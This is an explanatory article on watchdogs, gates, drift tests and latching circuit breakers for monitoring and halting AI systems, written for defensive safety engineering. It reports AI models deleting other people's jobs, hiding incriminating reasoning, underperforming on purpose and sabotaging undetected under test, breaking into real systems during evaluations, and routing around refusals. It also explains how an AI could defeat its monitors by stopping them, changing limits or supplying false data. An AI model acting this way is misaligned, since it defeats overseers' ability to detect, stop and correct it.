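# Watchdogs and circuit breakers for AI-driven systems: detection, shutdown and where to place the monitor

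## What watchdogs and circuit breakers do, and what changes when an AI is in control

A watchdog observes a running system and reacts to signs of trouble. A circuit breaker removes a system's ability to act once some quantity passes a set limit. Watchdogs began as hardware timers that restarted stuck computers, and circuit breakers began as switches that cut overloaded electrical circuits. Engineers now use both with AI systems, including controllers that fly spacecraft and software agents that issue commands on company servers. The AI or AI-driven controller being observed is the *supervised component*. A *monitor* is anything that observes this component or its effects and returns a verdict. A watchdog is a monitor that runs continuously beside the system.

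(The phrase "circuit breakers" also names a training method, from a paper by Andy Zou that the Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* lists among its resources, which interrupts harmful representations inside a model and is a different thing altogether.)

### The timer and the switch

A watchdog timer is a counter that runs down toward zero. The program it protects restarts the counter at regular intervals, which engineers call "kicking" the watchdog. If the program hangs, the kicks stop, the counter runs out, and the timer resets the processor. The interval is typically between ten milliseconds and about a minute. A basic timer checks only whether the kicks arrive, so it can detect only a complete hang, as In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* points out. It cannot show whether individual tasks are running on schedule.

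In a common type of household circuit breaker, the current flows through a coil and a strip made of two metals. A short circuit causes a surge, and the coil's magnetic pull immediately releases a latch. A smaller overload takes longer because it has to heat the strip until it bends and releases the latch. A spring then forces the contacts apart, which is called a *trip*. The spring already stores the energy needed to open the contacts, so the faulty circuit doesn't have to supply it. Most household breakers will trip even if someone is holding the lever in the "on" position. Unlike a blown fuse, a tripped breaker can be reset.

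Other fields have borrowed the idea. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) counts stock-market trading halts and the rapid shutdown of nuclear reactors as circuit breakers, because each is an automatic intervention set up before the emergency. Software engineers also use circuit breakers, with a trial state between "on" and "off".

All of these mechanisms have a sensor, a decision rule and an actuator. The process industries, which run refineries and chemical plants, write this division into their standards. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes the standard IEC 61511, which defines a safety instrumented system as consisting of sensors, "logic solvers" and "final elements". ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* describes the simplest case, in which a dedicated instrument detects a dangerous pressure or temperature, a logic solver compares the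 reading with a limit, and a valve closes. This happens only after the ordinary control system and the human operator have both failed to bring the process back under control.

| Mechanism | Sensor | Decision rule | Actuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog timer | Input that receives the kick | No kick before the counter runs out | Reset line to the processor |
| Household breaker | Coil and two-metal strip | Enough pull or bend to release the latch | Spring and contacts |
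| Safety instrumented system | Dedicated pressure or temperature instrument | Logic solver with a fixed limit | Shut-off valve |

The three parts can be in separate places. A household breaker has them all in one case, but on a high-voltage line a separate relay, often with its own battery power, usually senses the fault and signals the breaker to open. With an AI, the parts can be much further apart. The sensor alone could go in many places. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions the computing hardware and the model's internal computations, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the system's inputs, its outputs and its chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering). The monitor's three parts may therefore each be in a different place. A disconnect switch in a locked cabinet gives little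 protection if the program that decides when to use it runs on the AI's own server.

### An AI that dispatches batteries

Suppose a utility lets an AI run the batteries on a local power grid. Every few seconds the AI reads the meters and orders each battery to charge, discharge or wait. The single cable connecting the local grid to the main grid can safely carry up to 5 megawatts.

*Privilege* is the power to read, change, start or stop other parts of a system. The dispatcher needs only enough to read meters and send orders to batteries. It may well also get permission to restart crashed programs, install updates and edit configuration files, so that no engineer has to come in at night to do it.

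A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. On an ordinary evening, the safe state is simply to leave all the batteries idle and power the neighbourhood from the main grid. But if a storm has severed the cable and the batteries are keeping the lights on, disconnecting them would black out every house, including any with medical equipment. The utility then needs a *fallback controller*, a simpler and better-verified controller that takes over after a trip. It might be a fixed rule that raises battery output whenever the grid's frequency drops. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise calls for a verified alternative controller or a restricted mode, instead of an unconditional power cut, in autonomous driving, medical devices and industrial control. Engineers use the term *run-time assurance* for architectures in which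 a verified monitor can replace or correct an unverified controller's output during operation.

The monitor can fail too, so somebody has to decide beforehand what happens then. A *fail-closed* design blocks the AI's actions when the monitor is missing, broken or silent, while a *fail-open* design allows them. (Electrical usage is the reverse, because an *open* breaker passes no current. A fail-closed check on the AI's orders therefore works like a breaker that opens when it fails.) Gruetzemacher argues that a compromised breaker should default to disconnection. That seems right for most software agents, and for the batteries on an ordinary evening, but it is much less obvious after the storm. Refusing all new orders may also leave each battery carrying out the last one it received, which might have been to discharge at full power until empty. The designer therefore has to define a safe state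 for the batteries and the houses, as well as decide what happens to the orders.

### Stopped, or working and wrong

The watchdog timer was built for components that stop working. The Clementine spacecraft shows how much damage such a failure can do, and how hard it can be to say whether a component has stopped. According to Ganssle (2011), in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, Clementine had spent two months mapping the Moon and was on its way to an asteroid when, on May 7, 1994, its processor hit a type of arithmetic error it had already handled some 3,000 times. The data reaching Earth turned to nonsense and then froze. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. A hardware reset finally worked, but by then the thrusters had burned nearly all the fuel and set the craft spinning at 80 revolutions per minute, and the asteroid visit was cancelled.

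The designers had written a timeout to shut off a thruster in case it ran away, but the timeout was part of the same software and hung with it. The processor also had a hardware watchdog, which the project left unused over the objections of its lead software designer. Ganssle blames the loss on this omission, though he also reports that the software team doubted a simple watchdog would have caught the failure. According to the National Academies' *Mission Implementation*, Clementine also launched before the team had written and tested all of its software. People on the ground could eventually see that something was wrong because the data from the hung computer froze.

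An AI that takes a wrong action may give no such sign. Suppose that at six in the evening the houses are drawing 4 megawatts, and the dispatcher, working from a bad forecast, orders the batteries to charge at 2 megawatts. The cable now carries 6 megawatts against a limit of 5. The dispatcher's software still runs normally, answering every status query and resetting its watchdog timer on time, so the timer never fires.

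More elaborate timers don't help much here. A *window* watchdog rejects kicks that come too early as well as too late, because a crashed program will probably speed up or slow down. A *question-and-answer* watchdog sends the processor a small challenge, and the processor must compute the right reply in the right time. In Compliance Magazine describes this as a test of whether the system is running the right code in the right sequence, and engineers often choose it for the most demanding safety levels. The dispatcher would pass this test even while issuing the wrong orders, because it is running the right code in the right sequence.

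The electrical breaker on the cable does better, because it measures an effect in the world. It will trip eventually. Unfortunately it acts late, and it takes the whole neighbourhood down with it. A *gate*, meaning a check that an action must pass before it takes effect, could have caught the order earlier with one line of arithmetic:

charging power + household load ≤ 5 megawatts

If the houses were drawing 4 megawatts, the gate would refuse any charging above 1 megawatt. The gate works without any insight into the AI, but it requires a limit that somebody could write down in advance. Many harmful actions break no such limit. For example, if the dispatcher empties the batteries at five o'clock, two hours before a peak that the cable cannot carry alone, each individual order may still be within bounds.

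To catch that sort of thing, a monitor has to judge the quality of decisions. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes such "AI watchdogs" for controllers based on neural networks. One of them, BetterNet, is a statistical model that engineers fit before flight. They run the controller in simulation and correlate the network's intermediate activations (the numbers passing between its layers) with a chosen measure of performance. In flight, the activations then give a running estimate of how well the controller is likely to be doing, and a warning when it has left the conditions in which engineers validated it. This tells an operator more than a check that the controller is still running. But the paper acknowledges that the watchdog's predictions may become less certain outside those conditions, which is where an operator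 would most want to rely on them. The Singapore Consensus describes monitors in general as imperfect and vulnerable to adversarial attack.

In industrial plants, large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can fabricate plausible but false data, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian national cyber security agencies, wrote the guide with counterparts from several other countries. Their advice counts against trying to improve the monitor's judgement by making it a large language model.

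### When the AI can reach its own monitor

So far we have treated the monitor as safely separate from the AI. In practice, it runs on a machine that someone has to configure, supply with power and memory, and repair. The central problem is that the AI may be doing this work, even though the monitor must be able to stop it.

In the battery example, the gate might be a program on the utility's control server, where the dispatcher has administrator rights because keeping the server healthy is part of its job. If the server runs short of memory, the dispatcher may stop the program using the most, which could be the gate. Or the gate may keep rejecting orders that the dispatcher's own calculations support, and the dispatcher, instructed to clear recurring faults, may change the limit from 5 to 7. Either could happen without the AI wanting to escape control. If the gate fails open, stopping it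 lets the next bad order through. Changing the limit can let bad orders through even if the gate fails closed.

What a circuit breaker can achieve depends on whether the AI is working against its overseers. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, which ends once somebody breaks the coupling between systems, from adversarial loss of control, in which the AI adapts to each countermeasure. He recommends circuit breakers mainly for the accidental kind. He is writing about national or global catastrophes, but the distinction also applies to a single server. If a dispatcher stopped the gate by accident, it would presumably not interfere after the gate was restarted, whereas an adversarial dispatcher would interfere again.

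Designers of embedded computers have long faced this problem with runaway software that has no intent. Ganssle's rule is that software must never be able to reprogram the watchdog or anything the watchdog depends on, and he tells designers to imagine a malevolent deity guiding the runaway code. Commercial chips often break this rule. In one family he describes, a program can lock the watchdog's settings but can unlock them just as easily. In another, a program can write the watchdog's control settings only once, but it can change the address where the processor resumes after a reset at any time, which largely defeats the purpose. A crashed program would exploit these weaknesses only by luck, but an AI that has administrator rights and has read the manual could exploit them deliberately.

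People often call a monitor "independent" without saying what it is independent of, and three quite different arrangements hide behind the word.

The monitor may be part of the AI, as when the dispatcher reviews its own orders before sending them or a safety routine sits inside the same program. Clementine's thruster timeout was of this type. A fault in the controller is then liable to affect the check too. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several safeguards together.

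Or the monitor may be outside the AI but within its reach, like the gate on the shared server. Such a monitor can work correctly and still be defeated. Ganssle was present when a hardware fault crashed the software of an industrial gauge that measured hot steel with gamma rays. The watchdog correctly closed the lead shutter over the radioactive source. But the crashed code was still running, and it made the watchdog reopen the shutter while the company's vice-president of engineering had his head in the path of the beam. An operator would at least want to know whether anyone has altered a monitor within the AI's reach. *Attestation*, cryptographic evidence of which software a machine is running, can be used to check this.

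Finally, the monitor may be out of the AI's reach and still rely on information the AI supplies. For example, the utility might move the gate to a sealed device on which the dispatcher has no account, but have the device take the battery level from a summary the dispatcher compiles. If the summary gives 60 per cent when the true figure is 5, the device will apply a sound rule to a false number. An ordinary watchdog timer has the same weakness, even on its own chip, because the program it monitors produces the kick. In Compliance Magazine gives good reasons for moving the timer off the processor, which protects its clock and power supply, but the move doesn't make the kick better evidence that the program is working properly.

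The utility therefore has to ask about independence separately for the sensor, the decision rule and the actuator. A relay on the neighbourhood's cable, with its own current sensor, a fixed limit and a charged spring, would be independent in all three, as long as the dispatcher cannot change its settings. It is close to what security engineers call a *reference monitor*, a check that the AI can neither bypass nor alter and that is simple enough to verify. But the relay covers very little of what the utility cares about. It can protect the cable from overload, but it cannot predict that the batteries will be empty at seven. A monitor that could would need forecasts, charge levels and a lot of software, and the dispatcher might supply or maintain any of these. Even the relay depends on whoever installed its firmware and chose its limit. Security engineers call the component whose correctness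 everyone assumes the *root of trust*. A utility that lets the dispatcher update relay firmware has made the dispatcher part of it, probably without meaning to.

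## How a monitor detects unsafe behaviour

The relay on the neighbourhood's cable measures a single quantity. A monitor that judges more of an AI's behaviour needs more information, which can range from the timing of a message to the numbers inside the model. Signals from deeper inside the system are closer to the AI's decisions but easier to misread.

### Timing, rates and limits

A *heartbeat* is a regular message showing that a component is still running, such as the kick to a watchdog timer. Heartbeats and timing windows catch hangs and overloaded processors, but not wrong commands sent on time, like the battery dispatcher's. Designers can catch a few more failures by giving each task its own deadline. For example, an agent (an AI that carries out tasks by running commands and calling other software) may answer every status query while one of its tasks has been waiting for a reply since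 yesterday, and a deadline on that task would reveal the delay.

A monitor can also track how much the AI consumes and how often it acts, using measures such as processor time, network traffic, money spent and files deleted per minute. This catches runaway loops and repeated mistakes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of a document from the AI developer Anthropic, describes how one of the company's agents deleted many jobs on a computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. A cap of ten deletions a minute would probably have limited the loss if the agent deleted the jobs one at a time. But a cap would not stop a single command that wipes a database, or harm done slowly.

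Other limits apply to the state of whatever the AI acts on, such as the load on a cable or the free space on a disk. The simplest algorithm is a fixed threshold, which raises an alarm whenever the reading exceeds it. Unfortunately, noise can push a reading back and forth across the line. If the utility sets an alarm at 4.8 megawatts and the meter reads 4.7, 4.9, 4.7 and 4.9, the alarm goes on, off and on again. *Hysteresis* prevents this by using two thresholds:

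- If the alarm is off and the load rises above 4.8, switch it on.
- If the alarm is on and the load falls below 4.3, switch it off.
- Otherwise, change nothing.

With the same four readings, the alarm now comes on once and stays on. The gap between the thresholds has to be wider than the noise, but a very wide gap would keep the batteries restricted long after the danger has passed. A limit on physical state works whatever caused the problem, including unforeseen causes. However, it misses harm that no sensor measures, and it reacts only once the state has started to change.

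### Rules over sequences

Some actions are harmful only because of what was or wasn't done before them. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives the example of an agent that responds to computer incidents by collecting diagnostics, creating a checkpoint (a saved copy to return to), applying a repair and sending a report. A monitor could require an approval and a recent checkpoint before any repair. Checking a running system against a formal rule like this is called *run-time verification*.

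Engineers often write such rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about order and time. If "recent" means at most three events ago, the rule is:

G (repair → P approval ∧ P≤3 checkpoint)

G means "at every step", P means "at some earlier step", and P≤3 means "at most three steps ago". The monitor has to store only a yes-or-no value for the approval and a counter for the checkpoint. It updates both after every event, so it doesn't have to reread the history.

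| Step | Event | Approved? | Events since checkpoint | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads diagnostics | No | None yet | Allow |
| 2 | Agent creates checkpoint | No | 0 | Allow |
| 3 | Agent requests repair | No | 1 | Block: no approval |
| 4 | Engineer approves | Yes | 2 | Record |
| 5 | Agent reads diagnostics | Yes | 3 | Allow |
| 6 | Agent requests repair | Yes | 4 | Block: checkpoint too old |
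| 7 | Agent creates checkpoint | Yes | 0 | Allow |
| 8 | Agent requests repair | Yes | 1 | Allow |

Suppose an engineer decides that diagnostics are harmless and stops sending those events to the monitor. The monitor then never receives step 5, so the counter stands at 3 when the agent makes its second request, and the monitor allows the repair with a stale checkpoint. Ferrando warns about this kind of filtering. The approval must also be for the incident in question and come from a trustworthy source, because an agent's statement that it has approval is not evidence of approval.

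After step 3, a monitor for the rule "the agent never requests an unapproved repair" would correctly count that rule as permanently broken. If the system blocks everything while any rule is broken, it will refuse the acceptable request at step 8. The monitor in the table avoids this by checking only whether the current request is acceptable, given what has actually taken effect.

Sequence rules catch forbidden combinations of actions that are harmless on their own. They miss combinations that nobody thought to forbid and bad choices made in the right order. For example, an engineer may approve the wrong repair before it is carried out.

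### Slow drift

Suppose the dispatcher's demand forecasts slowly get worse, perhaps because people on the street have bought electric cars. No single forecast is bad enough to trip a limit. The *cumulative-sum* test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. First the monitor converts each forecast error into a number x, the distance above the normal average in standard deviations. It then keeps a running score S, starting from zero:

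Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when the score S exceeds a limit h. Each update subtracts an allowance k, which the designer usually sets to half the shift worth detecting, so that S falls back towards zero during normal operation. S is never allowed below zero, because a negative score built up over a long normal period could hide a later problem.

With k = 0.5 and h = 4, readings of 0.2, 1.1, 0.9, 1.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 1.3 give scores of 0, 0.6, 1.0, 1.9, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.1. The alarm sounds at the seventh reading, when the score first exceeds h. A fixed threshold at three standard deviations would not have triggered an alarm on any of these readings.

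A higher h means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. For independent, normally distributed readings with k = 0.5, standard approximations give these averages:

| Limit h | Readings between false alarms | Readings needed to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 340 | about 8 |
| 5 | about 930 | about 10 |
| 8 | about 19,000 | about 16 |

Raising h is well worth the extra delay, because the delay grows roughly in proportion to h while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. With one reading a minute, raising h from 4 to 8 adds eight minutes of delay and reduces false alarms from one every six hours to about one every two weeks. Real readings are rarely independent, though. A heatwave makes every forecast inaccurate for a week, and false alarms then occur much more often than the table shows.

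Drift tests catch gradual changes. They can miss a single harmful act, which hardly moves the score, and an AI that has behaved badly from the first day, because its bad behaviour is the baseline. An adversarial AI could also continue for a long time by keeping its average deviation below k, since the test would then raise an alarm only by chance. An alarm shows only that behaviour has changed, which may be because the dispatcher is responding sensibly to a new electricity tariff.

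### Written reasoning and internal activations

The signals described so far come from an AI's actions. A monitor, usually another language model, can also read the AI's written reasoning, its chain of thought, which may reveal a plan before the AI breaks a rule. Anthropic told the US Congress about a cybersecurity test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 was about to publish a software package. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, which quotes Anthropic's reply, the model recognised that publishing would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". A rule about package uploads would have detected the upload but not the model's doubt about whether it was in a simulation, which appeared in its reasoning.

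But a model can act on reasoning that it doesn't write down. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. The more detailed system card, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, and had counted this in favour of monitoring them.

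OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade. The company found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text, and it judges Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The lower count may well reflect better behaviour, but if the monitor relies partly on incriminating reasoning, a model will also receive fewer flags when it writes less of that reasoning. The count is therefore weaker evidence for Astra than it would have been for Sol.

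Training can make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is really doing. Developers try to avoid rewarding models this way, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several misconfigurations caused a fraction of the company's training runs to use the chain of thought in rewards.

A monitor can read the model's internal activations, as BetterNet does in a spacecraft's controller. For a language model, a common tool is a *probe*. Engineers collect activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. At run time, the monitor computes this sum and compares it with a threshold. A probe can pick up information that doesn't appear in the model's output. But it needs good labelled examples, and it may learn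 something that merely accompanies deception in those examples, such as a particular topic. It also needs access to the model's internals, which customers who use the model over the internet don't normally have.

Activations can show whether a model treats its situation as a test. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Mythos Preview's internal patterns associated with awareness of being tested, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, according to the company's April 2026 risk report on the model. Anthropic says it has no direct evidence that this method would reliably expose misalignment that appears only when a model believes the situation is real.

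### What a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor with perfect signals can enforce only some policies. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider examined monitors that can only halt a program. Such a monitor follows one run of the program step by step and stops it just before a step that would break the policy. It has information only about the run so far. Schneider showed that any policy it can enforce must be a *safety property*, often summarised as "nothing bad happens". More exactly, whether a run complies must depend on that run alone, and any violation must occur at a definite step that nothing afterwards can undo.

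"The cable never carries more than 5 megawatts" is a safety property. The monitor cannot enforce "every empty battery eventually gets recharged", which is not a safety property, because the dispatcher might still charge a battery tomorrow, however long it has stood empty. No step ever breaks the policy, and halting the dispatcher would only make a recharge less likely. The monitor also cannot enforce "the orders reveal nothing about when a family is away", because it would have to compare this run with others in which the family had stayed at home.

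Adding a deadline turns the second policy into a safety property, because "within twelve hours" sets a definite moment of violation. The monitor still cannot enforce the policy by halting the system, since the deadline will pass anyway. Schneider's condition that a policy be a safety property is therefore necessary but not sufficient for enforcement by halting. A monitor with a fallback controller can switch to the fallback, which can charge the battery.

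A different objection comes from computability theory. Alan Turing and later Henry Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever behave in a given way. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, draws on related results to argue that nobody can reliably monitor advanced AI. He defines monitorability as the ability to predict a system's advanced capabilities and unsafe effects before they occur, for every possible input. His pessimism about monitorability in this sense seems reasonable.

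A run-time gate only has to check whether the AI's next action would break the rule, given what has already happened, which is easier than predicting the AI's future behaviour. Similarly, many programming languages check each read from a list as it happens by comparing the requested position with the list's length, even though no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever read past the end of a list.

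The gate can also refuse any action it cannot verify as safe. Undecidability rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still avoid approving unsafe actions if it is allowed to block some safe ones. Ferrando shows that if two histories look identical to the monitor but require different answers, no monitor with that view can be right about both. Refusing both prevents the harm but does not reveal which one was safe.

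When the proposed action is "run this program", the gate does have to predict what the program will do, and Turing's problem applies directly. The gate can refuse unfamiliar programs, or let them run in a confined environment where every effect must also pass the gate. Yampolskiy's argument still holds in one respect, because nobody can write a rule against a kind of harm they haven't foreseen.

Ferrando also proves that a gate keeps every completed action within a safety property if four conditions hold:

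1. Every effect passes through the gate.
2. The gate handles one action at a time, so that it always checks against what has really happened.
3. It rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate, actually stops the action.

The second condition is easy to overlook. If the cable has 1 megawatt to spare and the dispatcher sends two 1-megawatt charging orders at once, a gate that checks both before either takes effect will approve both. The first condition probably fails more often in practice, because a single unmonitored route to the batteries is enough to break it.

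### A thousand alarms a day

For anything less clear-cut than a cable limit, the monitor will sometimes be wrong, and because harmful actions are rare, its false alarms can far outnumber its correct ones. Suppose an AI system takes 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that detects 95 per cent of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless ones would, on average, catch nine or ten harmful actions a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

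- Real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9 per cent

Someone has to review about 1,010 alarms a day, more than 99 per cent of them false. Perfect detection would hardly help, because it would add only one real alarm every two days. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

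A rate of ten in a million is plausible. In a July 2026 document on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (single responses from the model), or fewer than 100 in a million. This figure includes only the attempts the monitor detected, so the true rate could be higher.

A second check on the alarms greatly reduces the number people have to read. If it discards 95 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 80 per cent of the real ones, about 58 a day remain, of which 7 or 8 are real. But overall detection drops from 95 to 76 per cent. These figures assume that the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first, which may not be true if both use similar AI models.

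### What false alarms did to Uber's test car

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle running the company's own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path.

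At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected that a collision was imminent, then took no action for one second. Uber had built in this delay because its software, still in development, often raised false alarms, and braking hard for each one would have been dangerous. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the danger, or the human operator was supposed to take over. When the second ended, it was too late to avoid the crash. The system was designed to brake fully only if that could prevent a collision, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently.

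The car, a Volvo, came from the factory with automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled this whenever its automated system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash in 20 variations. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. False alarms were a real problem, and the designers dealt with them by making the automatic response slower and weaker and relying on a person who had little to do for hours.

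By the time the NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019, Uber had removed the one-second delay and arranged for Volvo's braking system to stay active during automated driving. In 2024, US regulators issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking with pedestrian detection in new cars, with an original deadline of September 2029.

People still discount alarms, as they did in Uber's test programme. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. It found that in some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

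### How well AI monitors do now

Anthropic's April 2026 report describes in unusual detail how the company uses AI models to monitor other AI models. The monitors mostly work offline, reviewing an agent's actions after it has taken them. They flagged well over 80 per cent of the harmful examples in most of Anthropic's own test collections, but clearly fewer in the hardest ones. One monitor that reads only the agent's output sometimes missed cases in which the agent considered a harmful action in its reasoning and then rejected it.

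The monitors also flagged about 1 per cent of ordinary internal traffic. If nearly all of that traffic was harmless, their false-alarm rate was roughly ten times that in the example above. For one of the monitors, Anthropic reports that a second stage discards 95 per cent of the flags, leaving researchers around 50 cases a week to read. In a small trial, Anthropic mixed five harmful transcripts into a day's traffic, and the second stage passed on four of them. The second stage also dropped two real incidents that the first stage had flagged, in which Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of cluster jobs by mistake. Neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage concentrates on more catastrophic risks.

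A detection rate also applies only to the traffic the monitor checks. Anthropic's monitors covered most of the traffic from its most common agent tools, but one of them sampled only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic that involved tools. Even a monitor with 95 per cent detection would have about a 1 in 500 chance of catching a single harmful action in that traffic. The agent in ai.rud.is's account that deleted other people's jobs was outside the automated monitoring, and Anthropic learned of the deletions from the damage. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

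*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that outsiders cannot yet judge how effective these systems are. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often such attacks make it through every filter to a person. The trial with five transcripts starts to measure this, but it is far too small to give a reliable rate. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of realistic test attacks that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection.

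Unsafe behaviour can go undetected for months. Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, and the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, according to the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

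## How a circuit breaker halts an AI agent

A circuit breaker can block a single action or end an AI agent's whole task, and blocking one action leaves much more of the agent running. The breaker's designer has to choose among steps like these, make sure the breaker acts before the harm is done, and decide when the agent may start again.

### Closed, open and half-open

Software engineers mostly use circuit breakers to protect one program from another program's failure, a design that Michael Nygard popularised in his 2007 book *Release It!*. Suppose the battery dispatcher fetches a weather forecast from an outside service before each order. If the service hangs, each request waits until it times out, the waiting requests pile up, and the dispatcher may hang too. A breaker between the two programs prevents this by moving between three states:

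- Closed: requests pass through, and the breaker counts failures. If five requests fail within a minute, it opens.
- Open: the breaker refuses every request immediately, without contacting the service. After 30 seconds it becomes half-open.
- Half-open: the breaker lets one request through as a probe and refuses the rest. If the probe succeeds, the breaker closes and sets its failure count to zero. If the probe fails or gets no answer in time, the breaker opens again for another 30 seconds.

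As with an electrical breaker, "closed" means traffic flows. The breaker sends only one probe because a recovering service may have hundreds of clients waiting and could fail again if they all returned at once. If several copies of the dispatcher share the breaker, the breaker has to assign the probe in one indivisible step. Otherwise two copies could read the state as half-open and each send a probe.

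An agent may react to a refusal differently from an ordinary program. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, warn that a refused agent may retry so often that it fills the table recording the refusals. Their system therefore keeps one row per type of action, however often the agent tries it. An agent may also try another route to the same goal, and a breaker on the first route won't stop it.

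### Why a safety trip should latch

The forecast breaker can reset itself because the fault is in the service, which will probably recover with time. The probe uses almost no resources, and a successful one is decent evidence that the service is working again.

But when a breaker trips because of the agent's own behaviour, waiting 30 seconds won't correct a mistaken goal, and the probe is itself an action that could do harm. A harmless probe is also weak evidence that the agent is safe. If one in a hundred of the agent's actions is harmful, a single probe will look fine 99 times out of 100, and an adversarial agent could behave well for one action.

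A breaker that resets itself may do little more than slow the harm. Suppose a coding agent acts every two seconds and has started deleting other people's files. The breaker trips after five such deletions and lets one action through as a probe 30 seconds later. If the probe is always harmless, the agent deletes five files in ten seconds, waits 30 seconds, passes the probe and starts again, deleting more than 400 files an hour.

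A safety trip should therefore *latch*, meaning that the breaker stays open until someone outside the AI resets it. Emergency-stop buttons in factories work this way. The button stays down once someone has pressed it, and releasing it allows a restart without causing one. (Trading halts on stock exchanges, by contrast, often end on a timer.)

In software, a latch is a stored value. If the value is only in the agent's memory, restarting the agent clears it, so it has to be kept in permanent storage that the agent cannot write to. Resetting the latch should require a credential that the agent doesn't have and cannot get from another agent. Before resetting it, the person responsible should find out why the breaker tripped, fix the cause and check what the agent left behind.

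Latching makes false alarms disruptive, because a trip overnight can stop work until someone is awake to reset the breaker. A monitor that raises a thousand false alarms a day cannot latch the whole system each time. Most alarms could instead block a single action, which requires no reset. The designer can then reserve latching for severe or clear-cut events, such as contact with a forbidden network, and for repeated ones, such as three blocked actions in an hour.

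### From slowing an agent to cutting its power

A breaker can intervene in several ways:

| Intervention | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent | Rapid repetition | Everything, at a lower rate |
| Block one action | That action | The agent, which may try another route |
| Suspend the session | The agent's next steps | Commands already under way, sub-agents, scheduled jobs |
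| Revoke credentials | Requests that need those credentials | The agent itself, and access through other credentials |
| Stop the processes | The agent's programs on that machine | Scheduled jobs, sub-agents on other machines |
| Cut the network | Communication with other machines | Local programs and any local damage |
| Cut the power | Everything on that machine | Copies elsewhere, actions already sent |

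Some products offer several ways to halt an agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims the order to halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

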